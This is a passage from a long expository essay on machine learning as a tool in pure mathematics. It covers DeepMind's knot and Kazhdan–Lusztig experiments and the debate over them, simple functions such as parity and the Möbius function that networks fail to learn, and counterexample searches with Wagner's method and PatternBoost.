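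He does not extend this objection to the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, where the input is enormous and the relation is complicated. He grants that the network pointed to certain edges of the Bruhat graph that the mathematicians had not expected to matter. But he sees this as a new instance of experimental mathematics, in which mathematicians compute many examples and look for patterns. Davies, Veličković and colleagues themselves trace this practice to Gauss's tables of primes, and they cite the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which came out of computer calculations in the 1960s.

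Davis also stresses how much the network depended on experts. They designed it to resemble known algorithms, chose the training data and the versions of the graph to try, interpreted the result and proved the theorem. He wants to know how many versions of the input the team tried and how many failed, since this would show how much work the network saved. That is a fair request. In his 2023 essay, Williamson says that the network predicted the polynomials from the Bruhat graph with about 98 per cent accuracy, but he leaves out that accuracy came close to that for every coefficient only after the team switched to a subgraph suggested by earlier mathematics.

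Davis's argument about motives is harder to test. He writes of a "perverse incentive" for the mathematicians as well as DeepMind to stress AI's role, because its involvement made the results famous. The University of Sydney's press release, *Mathematicians use DeepMind AI to create new methods in problem-solving* (2021), says that DeepMind funded the research. An incentive does not prove that anyone exaggerated, but some of the publicity did overstate AI's role. The release's subheading says that machine learning had suggested new proofs, which is wrong for both results. DeepMind (2021) wrote, "we guided Professor Lackenby to discover a new quantity", though the network had only singled out three numbers, and a mathematician had to combine them into the slope.

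Davis's summary is not quite right either. He says deep learning was mainly useful here for marking many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying. But as Davies, Veličković and colleagues note, a network's failure to predict something does not prove a conjecture false. And the false conjecture about knots was disproved with specially built braids, without using the network.

### The knot experiment with smaller models

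Later researchers repeated the knot experiment, and their results bear on Davis's claim that the network was far too large. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), every connection has its own adjustable curve instead of a single adjustable number. *KAN* (2024), which introduced the design, used a very small network for the knots. It passes each of 17 inputs through its own curve, adds the results into a single number, and predicts the signature from that number. *CVKAN* (2025), which extends the design to complex numbers, repeated the comparison.

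| Model | Parameters | Correct signatures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's network | about 190,000 | 78% |
| Small network in *KAN* | about 200 | 81.6% |
| Network of the same shape in *CVKAN* | 527 | 83.5% |
| Small ordinary network (unpublished, reported in *KAN*) | 60 | 80% |

The differences of a few points mean little because the two tests are not directly comparable. The natural slope alone scores 78 per cent in the Nature paper and 83.1 per cent in *KAN*. The difference in size matters more. A model with 60 parameters did about as well as one with 190,000, so the relation was easy to fit and Davis was right that it did not need a large network.

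The small models are still neural networks, so they do not prove that conventional statistics would have worked. But they come close, because a sum of one curve per input is very similar to a generalised additive model, which statisticians have used since the 1980s. The knot paper also contains evidence. Davies, Juhász and colleagues write that they began with scatter plots of various invariants, and that the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and the real part of μ. Elsewhere they credit machine learning with this observation. They do not make clear whether the plots or the machine learning revealed it first, but the pattern is plainly visible in a plot.

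The small models also show that a ranking of inputs can mislead. According to *KAN*, DeepMind's network relied most on the imaginary part of μ, while the small network relied most on the real part. The real part alone gave 65 per cent accuracy and the imaginary part alone 43.8 per cent. The formula would lead one to expect this, since the imaginary part is positive by convention and only the real part can decide the sign of the slope. A mathematician who trusted DeepMind's ranking would have started with the less useful number.

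The small networks also did not find the natural slope by themselves. *KAN* includes a method that turns a trained network into a formula. The most accurate formula, which is right 84 per cent of the time, is a complicated combination of exponentials, sines and tangents that nobody would try to prove anything about. The program produced something similar to the slope, with extra terms and decimal coefficients, only after the researchers told it to look for a quotient. The mathematicians' version is much simpler and has a geometric meaning, which the proof uses.

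Much of this is hindsight. Anyone who repeats the experiment already knows that the signature is worth predicting and that a dozen geometric quantities are enough to do it. In 2020 nobody knew whether there was a relation at all, let alone a simple one. The team used reasonable standard settings without tuning them, and training took a few hours at most on a machine with a single graphics processor, so it hardly matters that the network was a thousand times larger than necessary. Davis is right about the method, but his point is more relevant to how we describe the discovery than to whether the experiment was a good idea.

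### What Williamson means by intuition

Williamson's public statements in December 2021 were enthusiastic. In his article for The Conversation, *Mathematical discoveries take intuition and creativity*, he says of the Kazhdan–Lusztig experiment, "Remarkably, for me, the model was providing intuition!" The article leaves the knot theorem to Juhász and Lackenby. A few weeks later he told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the models had supported the intuitive and creative side of mathematics in a way he had not felt from computers before.

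In the University of Sydney's release he goes further, calling this "the first time we have used computers to help us formulate conjectures". If "we" means mathematicians in general, this is wrong, and the abstract of his own Nature paper gives an earlier example, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. If he meant himself and his colleagues, it may well be true, since computers had been of so little use to him before. Davis's complaint about exaggeration does apply to the broader reading, which most readers of a press release would take.

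The two men also disagree about the word "intuition", which they use differently. For Davis, a piece of mathematics is intuitive when it connects with something familiar, such as space or motion, so that it makes sense without a calculation. Teachers convey this understanding with pictures and examples, never by reporting that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of a million cases, mostly because of features A, B and C. In his view, the network provided only that kind of report. He calls it "some advice as to which features of the problem seemed to be important", and adds that such advice is valuable.

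Williamson's examples of intuition are the chess grandmaster who senses that an opponent is in trouble and the surfer who knows where to wait for a wave. This sort of judgement takes thousands of hours to develop, and people who have it usually cannot explain it. A trained network's predictions resemble this intuition in some respects. They are based on a great many examples and are often right, but they come without reasons. The mathematicians could not acquire this ability from the network, however. They received a list of edges or a ranking of measurements, and had to work out for themselves why these mattered.

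Williamson puts the claim more modestly in his 2023 essay, writing that the applications so far support the thesis that deep learning is most useful for the more intuitive, "system 1" parts of mathematics. In psychology, system 1 is fast, automatic judgement and system 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning. He lists three system 1 tasks: spotting patterns, deciding where counterexamples might lie, and choosing which part of a calculation to do next.

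The last of these shows most clearly why unreliable guesses can be useful. Buchberger's algorithm, a standard method for working with systems of polynomial equations, allows several choices at many steps. Every choice leads to a correct answer, but some take far longer than others. Researchers have trained a model to make these choices, and Carlos Simpson has used neural networks in a similar way to shorten proofs in the classification of nilpotent semigroups, a type of algebraic structure. A bad guess in such a calculation only wastes time. In the 2021 experiments, a misleading hint might likewise have wasted weeks of the mathematicians' time, but it could not have made a false theorem true.

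This version of the claim does not require the network to understand anything, so most of Davis's objections do not apply to it. It was also about the tools available at the time. Williamson deliberately left large language models out of the essay and called their effect on mathematics difficult to predict.

By 2026 Williamson's description of the Kazhdan–Lusztig work had come very close to Davis's. Thomas quotes him as saying that the network was "telling me" which small part of the graph deserved his attention. Davis would probably object only to "telling". They agree on what the network did, and that people wrote the formula and the proofs. To that extent the dispute over "guiding intuition" is about wording, and the title of the Nature paper is defensible if it means that the network directed the attention of people who already had intuition. In the Sydney release, Juhász puts it the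 other way around, saying that machine learning works well "when guided by mathematical intuition".

### Murmurations and the worry about a one-off

The more important disagreement is about how often this will work. Davis counted one impressive example and one much less impressive one, and warned that some remarkable successes in the history of AI were never repeated on a second task. Adam Zsolt Wagner, then at Tel Aviv University, was more favourable. According to TechTalks, he told Nature that such a tool could save a mathematician from spending months on a statement that turns out to be false, but he too thought it unclear how broad the impact would be. In 2023 Williamson wrote that it would be very interesting to find further cases in which saliency analysis led to new theorems, which suggests that he knew of few.

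He now cites the murmurations of elliptic curves as another success for machine learning on a modest scale. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. For every prime p, one can count its solutions modulo p, where only remainders after division by p matter. For p = 5 there are eight pairs (x, y), plus a point at infinity added by convention, which makes nine. The number a_p is p + 1 minus this count, so here it is 6 − 9 = −3. Each curve also has a rank, which measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured, roughly, that the counts modulo p determine the rank.

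Murmurations appear when one averages a_p over many curves of the same rank and similar size and plots the average against p. The average rises and falls in a wave that differs between rank 0 and rank 1. The name compares the plots to flocks of starlings. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov discovered the pattern with the help of machine learning. Williamson, as quoted by Thomas, calls it a "completely new and beautiful observation" that led to an explosion of activity.

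This is good evidence that the successes of 2021 were not a fluke. A different group, in a different part of mathematics, used machine learning to find something that specialists had missed in about sixty years of computing the same numbers. The discovery also fits Davis's description very well. Elliptic curves are the classic subject of experimental mathematics, with huge tables of examples, and the discovery is a pattern in averages that is visible in a plot.

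We can't tell from murmurations how often a mathematician who tries this method will get anything out of it. Successes become famous while failed attempts mostly go unpublished, so the success rate could be low despite two or three good examples. Davies, Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs many computable examples and a pattern that shows up in them. Many problems in pure mathematics offer neither.

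## Simple functions that neural networks fail to learn

In his 2023 essay, Williamson called deep learning's impact on pure mathematics modest but its impact on applied mathematics enormous. He warned that the tools need expertise and that nobody should expect them to work "out of the box". In a footnote, he admitted that it seemed silly to have to write that details matter in a technical subject, but many people had told him that one model works for everything and that training is easy.

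Much of Williamson's advice came from small experiments that anyone can repeat. In the first semester of 2022, he ran a course in Sydney called "Machine Learning for the Working Mathematician" with Joel Gibson and Georg Gottwald. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, the course aimed to build a toolbox of simple examples that show what machine learning can and cannot do. Students could train networks themselves in the course's notebooks. The second week's workshop was about the Möbius function from number theory, and the third week's was scheduled to continue it.

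### Four rules of thumb

Engineers developed neural networks for tasks such as recognising images and speech, which have little in common with most functions in pure mathematics. Williamson's rules describe what a mathematical problem should share with those tasks.

First, the function should be stable under noise. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after many of its pixels change slightly. Networks usually do badly on functions without this stability, but Williamson cautions that the value of a position in the board game Go is not very stable in this sense, yet networks evaluate Go positions very well.

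Second, the input should have many dimensions. Traditional methods such as Fourier series approximate functions well in low dimensions, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the dimension. Ten sample points along each axis make 1,000 points in three dimensions and 10^784 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels.

Third, all numbers in the network, from input to output, should stay within a fixed small range. Software packages often assume that inputs lie between 0 and 1, so one should divide grey values that run from 0 to 255 by 255 before training.

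Last, details matter, including the type and size of the network, the random starting values of the parameters, the step size in gradient descent, and how one turns a mathematical object into a list of numbers. Williamson recommends working with someone who has experience in deep learning research.

### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. For example, 1011000000 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Flipping any bit adds or removes a one, which always changes the parity. Engineers therefore use parity to detect errors in transmitted data, and the same property makes it as unstable under noise as a function can be.

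Williamson reports that a network can learn the parity of ten-bit strings if it is trained on a large share of the 1,024 possible strings, such as half. An ordinary network trained on only 10 per cent, about 102 strings, does not reliably predict the parity of the rest.

The examples help so little because changing any one bit of a string changes its parity. A string outside the training set has ten neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and on average about one of them is in the training set, so copying the answer of the most similar example gives the wrong result. A rule that ignores even one of the ten bits is right for exactly half of all strings, which is no better than guessing, so gradient descent cannot start from a rough rule and improve it.

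The problem is not that networks are unable to compute parity. If s is the number of ones, the sum

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − …

alternates between 0 and 1 as s grows. Ten terms are enough for ten bits, so a network with one intermediate layer of ten numbers can compute it. Nor do 102 examples contain too little information. Someone who suspected that the answer was the parity of some of the ten bits could work out which ones from ten well-chosen examples, by solving linear equations modulo 2. Training simply does not find the rule.

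*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) later explained this for transformers using average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on 101 bits it is 101. For the majority function, which is 1 when most of the bits are ones, it is only about 8, because flipping one bit can change the answer only when the bits are split 51 to 50. Hahn and Rofin prove that on long inputs, a transformer that computes a function as sensitive as parity stops doing so after a tiny change to its parameters. The right settings are therefore isolated points at the bottom of very steep valleys in the loss function, which gradient descent is unlikely to find.

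Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, go further and prove that random starting values almost surely miss the region where a transformer computes parity on long inputs. However, their theorem also applies to the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn well in practice, as Hahn and Rofin note. The theorem holds only for sufficiently long inputs, which may be far longer than anyone uses.

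Two other results qualify the rule about noise. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that a network with one intermediate layer can perfectly learn a parity that involves nearly all of the bits if the network's starting values are random signs. It also proves that a common alternative, drawing the starting values from a bell curve, fails under certain conditions. This dependence on starting values is good evidence for Williamson's rule that details matter.

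The other result is that parity becomes easy if the model may write down intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 it would write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, each of which depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) both prove that such steps help, the latter for the parity of all the input bits. But when the training examples have to include the steps, somebody must already know how to compute the function, so a mathematician looking for an unknown rule cannot supply the steps.

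### The Möbius function

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(12) = 0 because 4 divides 12, μ(6) = 1 because 6 = 2 · 3, and μ(30) = −1 because 30 = 2 · 3 · 5. When n has no such square factor, μ(n) is a parity like that of a string, except that it counts prime factors instead of ones. Williamson reports that the Sydney course tried to train a network to predict μ(n) "without much luck!".

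Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, tried again with small transformers of about ten million parameters. He trained them on 1.8 million numbers below 10^13, representing each number n by its remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes. He withheld n itself because a network that receives it can learn to check whether 4, 9 or 25 divides it, and this check alone predicts with about 97 per cent accuracy whether n has a square factor. Nobody would learn anything from such a network, despite its accuracy.

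From the remainders, the transformers predicted μ(n) correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for always answering 0. When Lowry-Duda separated the cases, he found that the models could not tell 1 from −1. They had only learned something about square factors, predicting whether n has one with 70.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.8 per cent for always answering that it has none.

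He then gave a transformer only the remainders modulo 2 and 3, and its accuracy hardly fell. This led him to an explanation he could prove. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, so even numbers have square factors much more often than odd ones. Guessing that an even number has a square factor is right 59.5 per cent of the time, and guessing that an odd number has none is right 81 per cent of the time, which averages to about 70 per cent. Experiments with a network had again helped a mathematician find the part of the input that mattered, though this time the result was elementary.

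In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Alexey Pozdnyakov (2026), one of the discoverers of murmurations, has since proved that some methods must fail. His result covers ordinary networks of any size, trained by a noisy version of gradient descent. The input is either the remainders of n modulo many primes or the digits of n in a prime base, with each remainder or digit represented as a point on a circle. If the number of training steps and their precision grow at most polynomially with the length of the input, then for long inputs the trained network almost never does meaningfully better than always answering 0. For remainders, the proof relies on Harold Davenport's 1937 theorem that the Möbius function has almost no correlation with any regular wave.

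Pozdnyakov points out that his assumptions are easy to break. For example, they do not cover a transformer that learns its own representation of the digits. He still expects that no method can learn the function in a meaningful sense. Lowry-Duda expects that better results than his are possible, and he has set a challenge to tell 1 from −1 with more than 51 per cent accuracy, using inputs that are quick to compute. Both could be right, since a theorem about very long inputs does not rule out a small advantage for numbers with thirteen digits.

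Williamson presents the Möbius function as a relative of parity, but a network's failure to learn it is little evidence of a weakness specific to neural networks. A child can compute parity, so a network that cannot learn it has a weakness that other methods lack. The obvious way to compute μ(n) is to factor n, and nobody knows a significantly faster method, so a network that learned μ for large numbers would be a mathematical sensation.

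### Descent sets

Some functions are hard to learn only because of how the network receives its input. Williamson gives the example of a permutation's descent sets. The right descent set contains every position where the number is larger than the one after it. The left descent set contains every number i such that i + 1 appears to the left of i.

Reading the permutation 231 from left to right, 2 is smaller than 3, but 3 is larger than 1, so the only descent is at position 2 and the right descent set is {2}. The left descent set depends on the positions of the numbers. Since 2 is to the left of 1, the set contains 1. It does not contain 2, because 3 is not to the left of 2, so the left descent set is {1}.

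The left descent set of a permutation is the right descent set of its inverse, so a mathematician would expect the two sets to be equally difficult to predict. Williamson trained a network with intermediate layers of 500 and 100 numbers on permutations of 35 numbers, written as lists. It learned to predict right descent sets with high accuracy in a few seconds. It got almost no left descent sets right, even after much longer training.

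This contrast is real, but the way answers are scored may exaggerate it. Each answer consists of 34 decisions. If an answer counts only when all of them are right, a network that gets each decision right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right less than 3 per cent of the time. Williamson notes that with fewer numbers and more training the network seems able to learn left descents, though with much more difficulty.

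Right descents are easy to compute from the list because they only require subtracting neighbouring entries. For 231 the differences are 2 − 3 = −1 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the positive second difference marks a right descent. A single matrix computes these differences for every permutation. For left descents, the network first has to find where each number is, and no single matrix can compute those positions from the list.

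Williamson then wrote each permutation as a matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j where the number j is at position i, and zeros elsewhere. For 231 the rows are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The inverse permutation has the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and the difference between left and right disappeared in training. A network can now find the position of a number by multiplying the entries of its column by 1, 2 and 3 and adding the results. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are therefore at positions 3, 1 and 2, and subtracting neighbours works as before. The choice of input had also mattered in the Kazhdan–Lusztig experiment.

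### Eigenvalues and the choice of training data

Williamson's last simple example is a success. François Charton of Meta AI trained transformers on problems about matrices (*Linear algebra with transformers*, 2021). In one problem, the input is a symmetric 5 × 5 matrix and the output is its five eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions. Charton tried several ways of writing numbers as tokens, the units a transformer reads, including one that turns 3.14 into a single token from a vocabulary of 30,000. With this vocabulary, the model starts with no information that 3.14 is close to 3.13, or even that its tokens stand for numbers. After training, the total error was still below 1 per cent for 99.7 per cent of the test matrices.

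This accuracy depended on the training set. Charton first used Wigner matrices, whose entries he drew independently from the range −10 to 10. He also built matrices from eigenvalues drawn from a chosen distribution, such as the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and produces very large values fairly often. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, allowing an error of up to 2 per cent.

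| Training matrices | Tested on Wigner | Tested on positive eigenvalues | Tested on Laplace eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigner | 100 | 0 | 26 |
| Wigner and positive | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Laplace | 99 | 100 | 96 |

Williamson finds the last row remarkable because, he writes, the Laplace-trained model's training data did not include a single matrix with only positive eigenvalues. That claim is doubtful. If Charton drew the five eigenvalues independently from a distribution centred on 0, each was positive half the time, so about one training matrix in 32 had only positive eigenvalues. Wigner matrices have only positive eigenvalues far less often, because their eigenvalues tend to be spaced apart. The result may therefore be less mysterious than it looks, but the advice to choose training data carefully is still sound. Charton's follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), reports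 that a good training set also reduces the number of examples a model needs.

When Charton tested the Wigner-trained model on Wigner matrices with 1.3 times the usual spread, its accuracy fell to 2 per cent. Transformers automatically rescale their intermediate numbers, which takes care of part of the rule about a fixed range, but users still have to keep the inputs within the range of the training data.

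The rule about noise explains his failures with matrix inversion. The best model inverted about 90 per cent of 5 × 5 matrices to within 5 per cent. Nearly all its mistakes were on matrices where a small change in the entries can greatly change the inverse, and every numerical method has trouble with these.

As for the rule about dimension, a simpler tool is often available for small inputs like these, as with the knots. Charton says that existing software computes eigenvalues faster and more accurately, and he does not suggest replacing it.

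### Arithmetic

Transformers can approximate eigenvalues, but they have trouble with exact multiplication. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) calls multiplying long numbers brittle even for the leading language models, though the work it cites for this is from 2019 and 2025. Carrying is the main difficulty. The sum 4999 + 5000 is 9999, while 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. In multiplication the carries are larger and can run across several columns.

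Transformers also learn the digits of an answer in a different order than people do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that models trained on addition learned the leading digit first and then worked down to the units, although carries move from the units up. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, the models learned the digits from both ends inward.

Better training data helps here too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports that extra separator symbols in the input let small transformers learn the carries in four-digit multiplication without writing out any steps. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) taught a model of about ten million parameters to do long division digit by digit, which raised its accuracy from 4 to 60 per cent. The model still gets four in ten answers wrong, which is too unreliable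 for mathematicians to use.

### Writing a program instead

Parity is hard to approximate from examples, but one line of code can compute it. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. They show a language model 100 examples of an unknown function and ask for up to five short programs that might compute it. They then test the programs on another 100 examples and keep the best one.

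For parity on 100 bits, transformers trained from scratch on the same 200 examples were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model, wrote a program that was right every time. In a harder version, the answer was the parity of ten hidden bits among the 100. Trained networks stayed near chance even with 100,000 examples. GPT-5-Thinking again found a perfect program, but only when it could run code while it worked. Otherwise, its programs were no better than chance.

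So Williamson's rule about noise still holds for networks that learn a function directly from examples, but it does not limit a language model that writes code. That method works only if the model proposes the right program. Parity and primality are both textbook functions, and GPT-5-Thinking also scored 100 per cent when testing whether 100-digit numbers are prime. When the question was whether the number plus 47 is prime, its score fell to 81 per cent, although the correct program is hardly any longer.

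## Searching for counterexamples with PatternBoost

In his 2023 essay, Williamson dreams of a "bicycle for the mind", an easy and flexible tool for exploring possibilities and looking for counterexamples. He says he has lost many days trying to prove statements that turned out to be false. A neural network can help even if most of its output is worthless, because one counterexample disproves a conjecture and anyone can check it without trusting the network.

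Williamson thought mathematicians were "certainly not there yet". In his view, Adam Zsolt Wagner had come closest with a method published in 2021.

### Building a graph edge by edge

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, explains his method using a conjecture about two numbers attached to a graph. The matching number μ is the largest number of edges that can be chosen so that no two share a point. The other number, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that has a 1 for every two points joined by an edge and 0 elsewhere. If you can give every point of a connected graph a positive weight so that its neighbours' weights add up to k times its own, with the same k for every point, then λ equals k.

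The conjecture was that every connected graph with n ≥ 3 points satisfies

λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

A star has one central point with an edge to each of the other n − 1 points, and no other edges. Every edge uses the centre, so μ = 1. Suppose the centre has weight √(n − 1) and every other point has weight 1. The weights of the centre's neighbours add up to n − 1, which is √(n − 1) times the centre's own weight. Each outer point's only neighbour is the centre, whose weight is √(n − 1) times that of the outer point. So λ = √(n − 1) and the two sides of the conjecture are equal, which means a counterexample has to do slightly better than a star.

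Wagner treated the search as a one-player game. A graph with 19 points has 171 possible edges, and the program goes through them in a fixed order, accepting or rejecting each one. The network receives two lists of 171 numbers, one marking the edges accepted so far and the other marking the edge under consideration. It outputs a probability, and the program accepts the edge with that probability. The program computes λ + μ only after it has gone through every edge.

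The program builds many graphs in this way and keeps, say, the 10 per cent with the lowest λ + μ. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make the choices that led to these graphs slightly more likely, and builds new graphs with the adjusted network. This is called the cross-entropy method. To attack a different conjecture about graphs, one only has to replace the score.

In Wagner's runs the graphs soon became trees, which are connected graphs without closed loops. After about 5,000 rounds, which typically take a few hours on an average PC, the score fell below the conjectured minimum. The counterexample has two centres with eight outer points each, and one more point that links the centres. If the centres have weight √10, the outer points weight 1 and the linking point weight 2, then the weights of each point's neighbours add up to √10 times its own weight, so λ = √10. For each centre,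 for example, the sum is 8 + 2 = 10. Every edge has an endpoint at one of the two centres, so μ = 2. The sum λ + μ is about 5.16, while the conjecture requires at least √18 + 1, or about 5.24.

The conjecture fails for 18 points, although Wagner writes that it appears to be true for up to 18. Removing one outer point from his graph lowers λ² from 10 to (17 + √5)/2, or about 9.62. This brings the sum to about 5.10, just below the 5.12 that the conjecture requires for 18 points. So even when such a search finds nothing, a counterexample may be very close by.

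Wagner didn't know when he tried this conjecture that Dragan Stevanović had already disproved it with a graph of 600 points. But the same program also settled open questions, sometimes with human help. One conjecture was that a certain quantity computed from the distances in a graph is always positive. After a few days, the program's best graph on 30 points still had a value of about 0.4. Wagner noticed that all the best graphs had the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle, and stopped the program. He then varied this shape himself and found a counterexample with 203 points.

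### Alternating between two kinds of search

*PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wagner's simple network becomes difficult to train when an object takes more than a few hundred choices to describe. A graph on 33 points already takes 528. Williamson developed the PatternBoost method with François Charton, Jordan Ellenberg and Wagner for mathematicians without expertise in machine learning or a large company's computers. The method replaces the simple network with a transformer, which handles long sequences better, and combines it with a conventional search.

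They explain it using a problem with a known answer: finding the most edges a graph on 20 points can have without containing a triangle. The best graph splits the points into two groups of ten and joins every point in one group to every point in the other, which makes 100 edges.

The conventional half of the method is a local search, which improves a graph through small changes. It deletes edges until no triangles are left, then adds random edges until any further edge would create a triangle. Such a search easily gets stuck. For example, five points joined in a ring have five edges and no triangle, but any additional edge would create one, so the search stops. Joining each of two points to each of the other three gives six edges and still no triangle, but to get there from the ring, the search would first have to delete an edge.

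Charton and colleagues ran the local search 40,000 times on 20 points, starting each time from a graph with no edges. The most common result had about 66 edges, and the best had 99, which came up twice. They kept the top quarter of the graphs and wrote each one as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for every pair of points. They then trained a small transformer to predict the next piece of such a string, as a language model does with text, and used it to generate 100,000 new strings, of which only 37,000 had the right length to describe a graph.

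The new graphs went back into the local search, which now reached 99 edges 47 times and the optimum of 100 edges 46 times. After five more rounds, the transformer was producing almost only graphs with two groups of vertices and every edge between them.

Neither local search nor the transformer works well alone. Local search rarely gets near the best graph because it never rearranges the whole graph. The transformer learns some of the overall structure but makes small mistakes, and a few wrong edges are enough to create triangles. When the team left out the local search and only retrained the transformer on its best output, the best triangle-free graph after fifty rounds had 48 edges. In the full method, the transformer provides a roughly correct starting point and the local search repairs it.

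### The six-dimensional cube

PatternBoost's best-known result concerns how many edges you can delete from a hypercube without increasing its diameter. The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two of its points, counted in edges. A hypercube of dimension d has diameter d, since opposite corners differ in all d coordinates.

One way to delete many edges is to choose two opposite corners, a bottom and a top, and keep one edge from every other corner leading down towards the bottom and one leading up towards the top. If two corners are i and j steps above the bottom, a route between them through the bottom takes i + j steps, and a route through the top takes 2d − (i + j). These add up to 2d, so one is at most d, and the diameter has not grown.

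In six dimensions, the levels from bottom to top contain 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 corners. Between two neighbouring levels, this construction uses as many edges as the larger level has corners. In total, it uses 6 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 15 + 6 = 82 of the cube's 192 edges. Niall Graham conjectured that this construction uses the fewest possible edges in every dimension.

PatternBoost used a simple set-up for this problem, scoring each graph by its number of edges, with fewer being better. The local search added random edges until the graph had the required diameter, then removed random edges for as long as it kept that diameter. In five dimensions, PatternBoost found nothing better than the known construction. In six, it found a graph with 81 edges, which disproved the conjecture and was the first progress on the problem in 30 years. At each of several corners of this graph, the remaining edges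 either all lead up or all lead down, so the graph is not just a variant of the old construction.

Saving even one edge is enough to disprove the conjecture, and a computer can confirm the saving instantly by measuring the distances between all 64 corners. Such checks are worth making because the same paper contains an error. It lists 27 points in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, chosen so that no five lie on a sphere, but seven of them have a first coordinate of 11, 12 or 13, which puts them outside the grid. The list was probably decoded with the settings for a 9 × 9 × 9 grid.

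### Where PatternBoost did badly

Forbidding squares (closed loops of four edges) instead of triangles makes the problem much harder. For 33 points the maximum is 96 edges. Local search alone reached 89 in 50 million attempts. With the small transformer from the triangle problem, PatternBoost reached 91 in the same number. Larger transformers reached 93, and one of them finally found a graph with 96 edges after 116.5 million searches. Beyond 33 points, the results fell well short:

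| Points | Most edges possible | PatternBoost's best | Local searches (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 33 | 96 | 96 | 116.5 |
| 36 | 110 | 102 | 38.4 |
| 40 | 127 | 117 | 11.2 |

The last two rows make the method look worse than it is, because the larger problems got far fewer searches. Still, 116.5 million searches for a graph on 33 points is a lot for a tool meant to be easy to use.

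Small decisions and luck both affected the results. About a third of the small transformer's strings did not describe a graph. Adding a comma after every row of the matrix reduced this to between 5 and 10 per cent in the larger models, another example of how much the encoding matters. In one experiment, the team trained 20 transformers that differed only in their random starting values and random choices. Two learned much faster than the rest, and only these two found graphs with 93 edges or more.

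A search designed for one problem can still beat PatternBoost. The permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is the number of ways to pick ones so that exactly one is picked from every row and every column. The team looked for 25 × 25 matrices with a large permanent in which no three ones are arranged like the permutation 312. Simple local search reached 641,000, and PatternBoost raised this to 5,101,230. But after a two-week competition, a search the team had written for this problem narrowly beat PatternBoost with 5,200,384. In a 2021 paper, Wagner had already reported a permanent of 5,113,196, obtained by joining two smaller matrices, which is also higher than PatternBoost's result.

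PatternBoost can build on such specialised searches. One problem is to choose as many points as possible in a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Conventional searches designed for this problem ran for about three months in total, reached 108 points, and produced about a million good configurations. A transformer trained on these configurations, followed by a simple local search, found 110 points within a few days, though most of the work had gone into producing the training data.

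### Faster versions and harder problems

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses the triangle problem to teach PatternBoost. In *Axplorer*, Alfarano and Charton (2026) present a much faster implementation of PatternBoost from Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics. They report that it solved the 33-point problem without squares in two and a half hours on one graphics processor, for 3 dollars. It needed 2.6 million candidates instead of 116.5 million, which is about 45 times fewer, although they call it a "nearly 100x efficiency gain".

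Much of the improvement came from the encoding. PatternBoost described a graph by recording every pair of points, most of which have no edge, whereas Axplorer lists only the edges. For a graph on 30 points, this means at most 85 entries instead of 435. With the new encoding, the program reached the optimum of 85 edges after 2 million candidates, while with the old one it had reached only 81 after 15 million.

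These are the company's own figures. On its three test problems, Axplorer at best matched the known records, so the advance is that it needs less computing power, which matters a great deal to a mathematician working on a laptop. Alfarano and Charton found that most of what the transformer generates breaks the rules of the problem even late in training, so the local search is still essential.

An independent group has since tried Axplorer on three geometric problems. Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions* that applying it directly failed. They then varied the encoding, the local search and the quick estimate that ranks candidates before an exact calculation. For each problem, only one of the 27 combinations they tried reached the best value. They also put considerable effort into Wagner's older method but got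 only trivial examples.

Their one new record concerns unit squares in the plane. The task is to hit every square with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. In an easier version, each line can have a fractional weight, provided that the weights of the lines through each square add up to at least 1. The question is how large the ratio of the true answer to the fractional one can be. Suppose you place three squares so that a line can hit any two of them but never all three. Then you need two whole lines, but three half-lines are enough, so the ratio is 2 to 1.5, or 4/3. The best previously known ratio was 3/2.

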